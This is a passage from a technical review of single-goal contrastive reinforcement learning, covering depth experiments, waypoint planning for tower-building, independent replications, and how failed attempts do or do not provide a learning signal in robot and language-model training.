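A deeper network might collect better data or learn more from the same data. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues trained three agents in parallel. One agent, the collector, chose all the actions and filled a shared replay buffer. The other two, one with a deep network and one with a shallow network, learned only from that buffer.

In all three tasks tested, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one when both learned from a deep collector's data. Since the data was the same, the difference must have come from capacity. When the collector was shallow, both learners did about equally badly, so greater capacity didn't help without good data. Depth therefore improved both data collection and learning.

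This account fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who trained contrastive RL on recorded data. Increasing the network depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and slightly improved it in the third.

The collector experiment doesn't show that deep agents choose better places to explore, because a humanoid that can walk will collect more varied data than one that falls over, even if both head in the same direction. The critics provide some evidence about direction. In an ant maze where the agent must first move away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the route around the wall. A shallow critic like this could lead an agent into a dead end next to the goal, which may be relevant to the agent that got stuck when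 its goal was impossible to reach.

These agents pursued many goals during training, so the experiments don't show how depth affects exploration under one hard goal. The range of goals may also have helped SAC, which did poorly with a single goal in the original tasks. On the two humanoid mazes, contrastive RL with 64 layers didn't exceed SAC's final performance, even though SAC used a small network and a sparse reward.

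### Where longer tasks defeat it

Building a tower is convenient for testing longer tasks, because each extra cube adds another round of moving and placing. Park and colleagues used BuilderBench to compare ordinary contrastive RL with their planning method, C-Slerp. The goal in every episode was the complete tower, although its position on the table varied. This is close to the single-goal setting, because the agent was never given a shorter tower as a goal.

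C-Slerp gives the policy waypoints, which are intermediate targets between the current state and the goal. It calculates them from the critic's representations, so it doesn't need human-chosen subgoals or another network to propose them. A simplified version without the learned rotation uses waypoints that divide the angle between ψ(s) and ψ(g) into equal parts. If the two vectors are at right angles, waypoints at 30 and 60 degrees raise the cosine similarity between neighbouring points from 0 to 0.87, so each stage is a shorter step in the representation.

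The full method also chooses the number of waypoints, K. For each candidate value, it calculates

ψ(s)ᵀRᴷ⁺¹ψ(g)

where R is the learned rotation, which represents how states tend to follow one another. A higher value means that K waypoints are a better fit for the distance to the goal, and the planner samples K in favour of higher values. The policy then aims for the furthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable. The planner repeats the calculation every 10 steps, and it usually picks fewer waypoints as the goal gets closer.

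Ordinary contrastive RL matched C-Slerp on two-cube towers but fell behind as the number of cubes increased. C-Slerp built towers of up to eight cubes when the agent could apply forces directly to the cubes. When the agent used a gripper, which also has to grasp and release each cube, C-Slerp built towers of up to five. None of the five competing methods, including ordinary contrastive RL, built the five-cube tower with a gripper.

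The waypoints account for much of the difference. When Park and colleagues removed them but kept the rest of C-Slerp, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Any fixed number of waypoints also worked poorly on that task. Ordinary contrastive RL still did worse than C-Slerp when its time horizon was extended by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 or 0.999.

On the eight-cube tower, C-Slerp succeeded only when its vectors had at least 256 entries, four times as many as in the original SGCRL. This is some evidence that more compact representations don't always lead to better exploration, although a harder task may just need more entries.

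#### Is exploration the only problem?

An agent that never builds a tall tower may have failed to explore, or it may be unable to learn such a long task even from good data. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) trained contrastive RL on recorded data from cube tasks, so the agent didn't have to explore. Its success rate was 74% with one cube, 29% with two, 12% with three and 0% with four. The training methods and tasks differed from those in the tower experiments, but the decline suggests that exploration is only part of the difficulty.

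Korniak and colleagues also changed the critic to score sequences of three actions instead of single actions. When agents collected their own data in walking and maze tasks, this raised success rates by an average of 93% relative to ordinary contrastive RL. On recorded data, the success rate for the four-cube problem was still 0%. These experiments didn't test single-goal exploration either.

#### One distant goal in a maze

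Park and colleagues tested a single goal in two ant mazes by always commanding the most distant position. C-Slerp had the highest success rate in both. Ordinary contrastive RL and L3P, which searches a graph of landmarks, had some success. The other three methods, including SAC with hindsight relabelling, had none. This extends the single-goal result from a point moving through a maze to a robot that must also learn to walk, although ordinary contrastive RL was no longer the best method.

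Park and colleagues also report that strong exploration methods, including RND and a similar curiosity bonus, did not find a single success in a billion steps on a task such as the eight-cube tower. The paper gives no settings or number of runs for this test, so it is hard to tell whether better tuning would have helped. Still, the result suggests that seeking novelty is a poor way to find a tall tower, since cubes can be arranged on a table in an enormous number of new but useless ways.

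### Results from independent groups

Benjamin Eysenbach co-wrote the original SGCRL paper and all five later studies, by Bastankhah and colleagues, Nimonkar and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Korniak and colleagues. The first authors and several of the universities differ, so the later studies are not just one team repeating its own work. But every single-goal experiment described here shares at least one author with the original paper. No independent replication has been found so far, though one may exist.

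Independent groups have tested contrastive RL more generally, with mixed results. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur trained a policy that receives the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's representation, instead of the goal's coordinates (*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One version always pursued the final goal, and another pursued waypoints chosen from states it had already visited. The table gives average success rates over five seeds on five of their nine tasks.

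| Task | Ordinary contrastive RL | New input, final goal | New input, waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing a cylinder, easy | 4.4% | 74.2% | 55.4% |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, hard | 28.8% | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Ant moving a ball | 22.6% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Ant pushing an obstacle | 45.6% | 19.5% | 42.7% |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |

Pursuing the final goal worked better in the first three tasks. In the other two, most agents that did so failed to learn. Across all nine tasks, 38 of 45 agents that pursued the final goal reached it, compared with all 45 that used waypoints. Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that pursuing the final goal gives an agent little useful experience if it rarely reaches that goal early in training.

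This conclusion conflicts with the original SGCRL results, where the agent benefited from pursuing a goal it had never reached. But the evidence for the conclusion isn't strong. Ordinary contrastive RL also pursued the final goal, yet it succeeded in 46% of episodes on the obstacle task. The 8.4% in the humanoid maze has a margin of error of 9.6 percentage points. The final goal also varied between episodes, unlike in SGCRL. However, the failure of ordinary contrastive RL in the humanoid maze agrees with Wang and colleagues' results with shallow networks, so two separate groups have found the same limit.

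*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) compared contrastive RL with other methods on two ant mazes, using small networks and many varied goals. Contrastive RL did about as well as SAC with hindsight relabelling on the larger maze, and the paper's own method did better than both on the smaller one. Contrastive RL therefore had no clear advantage in this setting.

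Contrastive RL also has trouble with tasks where a mistake, such as a fall, ends the episode. With the correction from Li and colleagues, agents spent much more time at the goal in nine of the twelve tasks tested, and about as much or more in the other three. An agent whose episodes end early also has less chance to explore, but the study was about safety and did not measure skills before the first success.

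### Untested settings

All of these experiments ran in simulation. The single-goal agents received lists of numbers, such as positions and velocities, or units' health in StarCraft. Park et al. and Swaminathan et al. both name camera images as a next step, and Park et al. also name physical robots.

Image observations could help or hinder exploration. An untrained network might represent two pictures of a table almost identically if they differ only in the position of a small block, so all states would start out similar to the goal, as the theory requires. But training that made familiar pictures less similar to the goal might do the same to pictures with the block in a new place, and the agent would lose its incentive to move the block. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

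On a physical robot taking ten actions per second, the roughly 2 million steps before SGCRL's average first success on the peg task would take 55 hours of continuous movement, and a full training run would take more than 17 days. A person or machine would also have to reset the peg about 16,000 times before the first success. Some actions that seem harmless in simulation, such as punching a lid or knocking a block out of its bin, could damage a real robot or its surroundings.

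Some tasks are also hard to describe with a single state. Matthews and colleagues point out that many different states can satisfy a goal such as washing the dishes, and one state can satisfy several goals at once. They argue that contrastive RL can't handle such goals without modification. Their main test environment, the game Craftax, generates a new world for each episode, so a picture of a finished task from one world would never match anything in the next. Their agents instead pursued up to 512 conditions, such as holding one piece of wood.

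The StarCraft results show that this limit isn't absolute. Many states have a total enemy health of zero, but ICRL could still pursue that goal because every state has exactly one total. It also worked with a full observation that specified many irrelevant details. However, the battles didn't take place in freshly generated worlds, and someone still had to find a quantity that described success.

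In other tasks, success depends on what happened along the way. If a robot has to stir a pot for ten minutes without spilling, the pot may look the same at the end as at the beginning. An agent given only a picture of the finished task would then have no reason to pick up the spoon. An experimenter could add a timer and a record of spills to the state, but would have to decide which parts of the history matter. Single-goal exploration has not yet been tested on tasks of this kind.

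## What this shows about sparse rewards and learning signals

Researchers use "sparse" to mean different things. Reward sparsity is how rarely the agent earns a reward. Signal sparsity is how rarely the learning algorithm can learn something from the agent's experience. Both are separate from task information, which is what the experimenter tells the agent about success, for example through a goal observation or a measure of distance.

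In REINFORCE, or in Q-learning with starting values of zero, a sparse reward also means a sparse learning signal. This depends on the algorithm, since SGCRL never receives a reward but still learns from every episode.

| Agent | Reward before the first success | Useful signal from a failed episode | Task information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, sparse reward | Zero | No | Goal observation and distance threshold |
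| SAC, sparse reward and hindsight relabelling | Zero | Yes | Goal observation and distance threshold |
| SAC, dense reward | Changes with progress | Yes | Goal observation, distance threshold and measure of progress |
| SGCRL | None | Yes | Goal observation |

### The signal in one failed episode

An episode on the arm tasks lasts 125 steps. With a sparse reward, a failed episode gives the agent 125 zeros. SGCRL can instead pair each state with any later state from the same episode. With 125 states, the number of ordered pairs is

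125 × 124 / 2 = 7,750

Each pair of states, together with the action taken in the earlier one, can be a positive example for the critic. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 31,125.

This count overstates how much the agent can learn, because neighbouring states are nearly identical and many pairs repeat the same information. The pairs also cover only what happened in that episode. If the arm never touches the block, the agent can learn how the hand moves from the 7,750 pairs, but not how to move the block.

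The InfoNCE loss provides another measure. It gives a lower limit on the mutual information I, which is how much the current state and action reduce uncertainty about the future state:

I ≥ log N − L

Here N is the batch size and L is the average loss, without the log-sum-exp penalty. A critic that guesses at random from a batch of 256 has a loss of log 256, or about 5.5, so the bound is zero. A critic with a loss of 2 must have captured at least 3.5 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss can't be negative, so even a perfect score on a batch of 256 can certify at most log 256 nats. That equals 8 bits, the information needed to pick one candidate out of 256.

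The critic can learn more than the bound can show. The bound is at most about 3.5 nats for the batches of 32 in the monolithic-critic experiment. With vectors of length 1, it can't exceed 2 nats for any batch size, because the scores have a narrow range. The agents that Bastankhah and colleagues trained with such vectors still explored well, so good exploration doesn't seem to require a high bound.

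A reward that only distinguishes success from failure carries at most 0.69 nats per episode, when both outcomes are equally likely. Random actions on the arm tasks succeed at most 5 times per million episodes, and at that rate the reward carries about 0.00007 nats per episode on average. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the critic's, because the reward gives information about the task, while the critic learns what tends to follow the agent's own actions. A critic could score well by predicting the hand's position without learning anything about the block.

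### Why more signal is not enough

SAC failed to learn the arm tasks with either hindsight relabelling or a dense reward, which suggests that a plentiful signal is not sufficient. SGCRL's advantage could instead come from the structure of its representations, the goal observation, or poor tuning of the other agents.

#### The structure of the representations

The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments in small environments that changed the representations but kept the learning rule. When Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the tabular agent's vectors with separate similarity values, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples, even though the contrastive loss was the same. Each episode therefore provided about as much signal as before, but the agent used it far less effectively.

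The evidence from larger tasks is weaker because the robot arm's monolithic critic also trained on smaller batches, and the one in StarCraft still learned to win some battles.

#### The goal observation as supervision

A goal observation is a form of supervision, even though it is not a reward. Suppose the block's target could be any of 8,000 equally likely positions, 20 along each axis. An observation that shows the target gives the agent about 9 nats (log 8,000) of information before training starts. An agent that has only a sparse reward must search for the target, and each failed attempt rules out only one position.

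The experimenter also provides information by choosing what an observation contains. A list of numbers that includes the block's coordinates already separates the block from the rest of the scene, which a camera image doesn't do.

The StarCraft results are the clearest sign that the choice of goal matters, because the enemies' total health reflects partial progress, which a reward for winning does not. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that expressing the same task as a different goal can change how the agents learn.

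However, the goal observation can't be the whole explanation, because the SAC agents on the robot tasks had it too. Its content isn't always necessary for exploration either, since the tabular agent explored the whole maze with a random vector as its goal. The content may matter more on the robot arm, where there are far too many states for the agent to visit them all. To test this, researchers could train SGCRL on the bin task with an unrelated goal, such as the hand in a far corner and the block in its starting position, and count how often the agent learns to lift the block.

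#### Tuning of the other agents

Some of the competing agents might have succeeded with better settings, since earlier researchers had solved the arm tasks with dense rewards. Liu and colleagues write that they "do not claim that this is the best exploration method".

Poor tuning can't explain the results of experiments that changed one part of SGCRL, such as the one that fixed the representations of a patch of the maze. But it could plausibly explain much of the gap between SGCRL and SAC on the arm tasks.

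### Language models that fail every attempt

In some widely used methods, the signal really does disappear when every attempt fails. For n sampled answers to a problem x, GRPO and similar methods change a language model's parameters in the direction

(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where rᵢ is 1 if answer yᵢ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r̄ is the average reward for the group. If all n answers are wrong, then every rᵢ is zero, r̄ is zero, and so is the update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four algorithms with this property, including GRPO and REINFORCE. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, show that most existing methods also learn nothing from a problem the model always solves.

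This is a common problem in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a large maths collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model.

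A group of failures doesn't prove that the model can't solve the problem. As *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out, a model with a 5% success rate is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. But it will fail all of its first eight attempts 66% of the time.

#### Giving credit for partial answers

One remedy is to reward partial progress. In *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, only 16% of groups produced a gradient when the reward depended on the final outcome. Adding credit for each correct step raised the share to 99.6%, because two failed conversations in a group could receive different scores.

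*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on puzzles in an invented programming language. The model had to write programs that recognize a particular sequence of colours, and it failed all 128 attempts at each test problem. Training with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress. Rewarding each program for the fraction of test cases it passed helped at first, but this reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

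The researchers then switched back to the right-or-wrong reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau.

The plateau resembles SGCRL's long period without success, but the model was probably succeeding occasionally. Training used 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. Even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 correct programs for the algorithm to reinforce. The partial credit didn't work on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a fully correct program.

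A denser learning signal can also be less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a second model as a judge to give partial credit for wrong answers to maths problems. The judge could distinguish between answers even when all eight in a group were wrong, which happened on 823 of 5,584 problems. But on a set of 1,758 hard problems, training with the judge alone worked worse than training with the answer key.

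#### Adding easier problems

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a search task. The model received a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and had to find the path from the centre to a given end point. In the hard version, the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each.

The model never solved the hard version when trained on it alone, either with ordinary group-based training or with three more sophisticated methods. Two of those three methods score each step by completing the answer several times from that point and counting successes. No completion succeeded, so the step rewards, which were meant to be dense, were all zero.

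The researchers then used a stronger model to complete the answers in one of the methods. About 50% to 60% of steps now had a non-zero score, but the model they were training still failed and often began repeating characters. As with SAC on the arm tasks, a signal on most steps was not enough for the training to succeed.

Adding easier graphs did work, provided they were not too easy:

| Training graphs (branches × nodes per branch) | Result on the 10 × 10 graphs |
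|---|---|
| 10 × 10 only | No successes |
| 10 × 10 and 2 × 5 | Did not learn the task |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 2 | Did not learn the task |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 5 | About 85% accuracy |
| 5 × 5 only | About 65% accuracy |
| All four sizes | Learned the task |

When trained on graphs with only two branches, the model often tried just two branches on larger graphs and then gave up. When each branch had only two nodes, it could look up the answer without learning to follow a path or backtrack. The 5 × 5 graphs required both skills. A model that could follow a randomly chosen branch without error would solve the hard version one time in ten, so the original model lacked this partial skill and was not just unlucky.

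Qu and colleagues found the opposite on maths problems. A model trained on a mix of easier and hard problems solved fewer of the hard ones than a model trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to interference, in which training favours problems that already earn rewards and holds back progress on the rest.

The two results may differ because the easier graphs required the same skills as the hard ones, while the easier maths problems often did not. Sun and colleagues found direct evidence that shared skills matter. Their model learned the colour-sequence puzzles almost completely after training on pattern-matching puzzles, but not after training on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles. In a small experiment by Qu and colleagues with one hard problem, however, adding a closely related easy problem still slowed learning, so similarity is not always enough.

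Some researchers have the model create its own easier problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, train a teacher model to write practice problems and reward it when a student model improves on hard ones. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that a related method solved close to 10% of 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. Part of this gain could be chance, because the researchers chose problems that one ordinary run had failed to solve, and a second run might have solved some of them.

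*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead rewrites the hard problems in easier formats. It started with problems that a model had failed 64 times, and found that training on the rewritten versions also improved the model's accuracy on the originals.

#### Hints and explanations

Qu and colleagues got better results by giving the model the first part of a correct solution as a hint. Training on problems both with and without the hint helped the model solve them without it. Within 16 attempts, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems than a model given standard training. By contrast, rewarding the model for more random output did not make more problems solvable, and its output became uncontrollably random.

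Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, used failed attempts more directly. A 4-billion-parameter model tried to fix a software bug, saw the available test feedback and wrote an explanation of what had happened. The researchers then trained it to reproduce the explanation, not the actions. On two tasks where it had failed all 64 initial attempts, its success rate reached 1.75% and 3.29% after 40 updates.

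These numbers are too small to show that the model learned something it could not do at all before. A model with a true success rate of 3.29% on a task would fail all 64 attempts about 12% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.75% would do so 32% of the time. The success rate rose more on a third task, from 2 in 64 to 12%, but the model could already do that task sometimes.

### Why the robot result does not carry over directly

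SGCRL can learn from failure because a failed robot episode is still a correct example of how to reach the states it visited. The same is true of some language tasks, such as the graph search, where a path to the wrong end point is a correct answer to a question about that end point. But a wrong answer to a maths problem usually isn't the right answer to another useful problem, so it is much harder to relabel.

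The goal observation is also harder to apply to maths problems. A robot given the block's target position still has to learn how to move the block there. The equivalent for a maths problem would be the correct final answer, which a model could copy without learning to solve the problem.

Robots and language models also differ in what they must learn about their surroundings. A robot must learn how its movements affect the block, and SGCRL's critic learns this from the states that follow each action. When a language model writes an answer, each action only adds a piece of text to what is already there. A contrastive critic could learn which passages tend to follow others, but this might not help the model find a correct argument. The goal-similarity explanation also requires the representations of unexplored states to start out similar to the goal's, and a trained language model may already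 represent different texts very differently.

Observing zero successes also rules out less for a language model than it did for the robot arm. After 64 failures, a language model's true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 2.3% after 128 failures. The corresponding limit for random actions on the robot arm was 0.0005%. A language model that seems to start from nothing may therefore need only more attempts to find its first correct answer, while more attempts would have been hopeless for a randomly moving arm.

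The robot result may be more relevant to language models that act in an environment, such as agents that edit and run software. A program's output can serve as an achieved goal even if it isn't the output the user wanted. The choice of goal would still matter, because a goal that recorded only success or failure would be useless before the first success, as in StarCraft. A goal that recorded which tests passed could be useful earlier, since those results could change before then.
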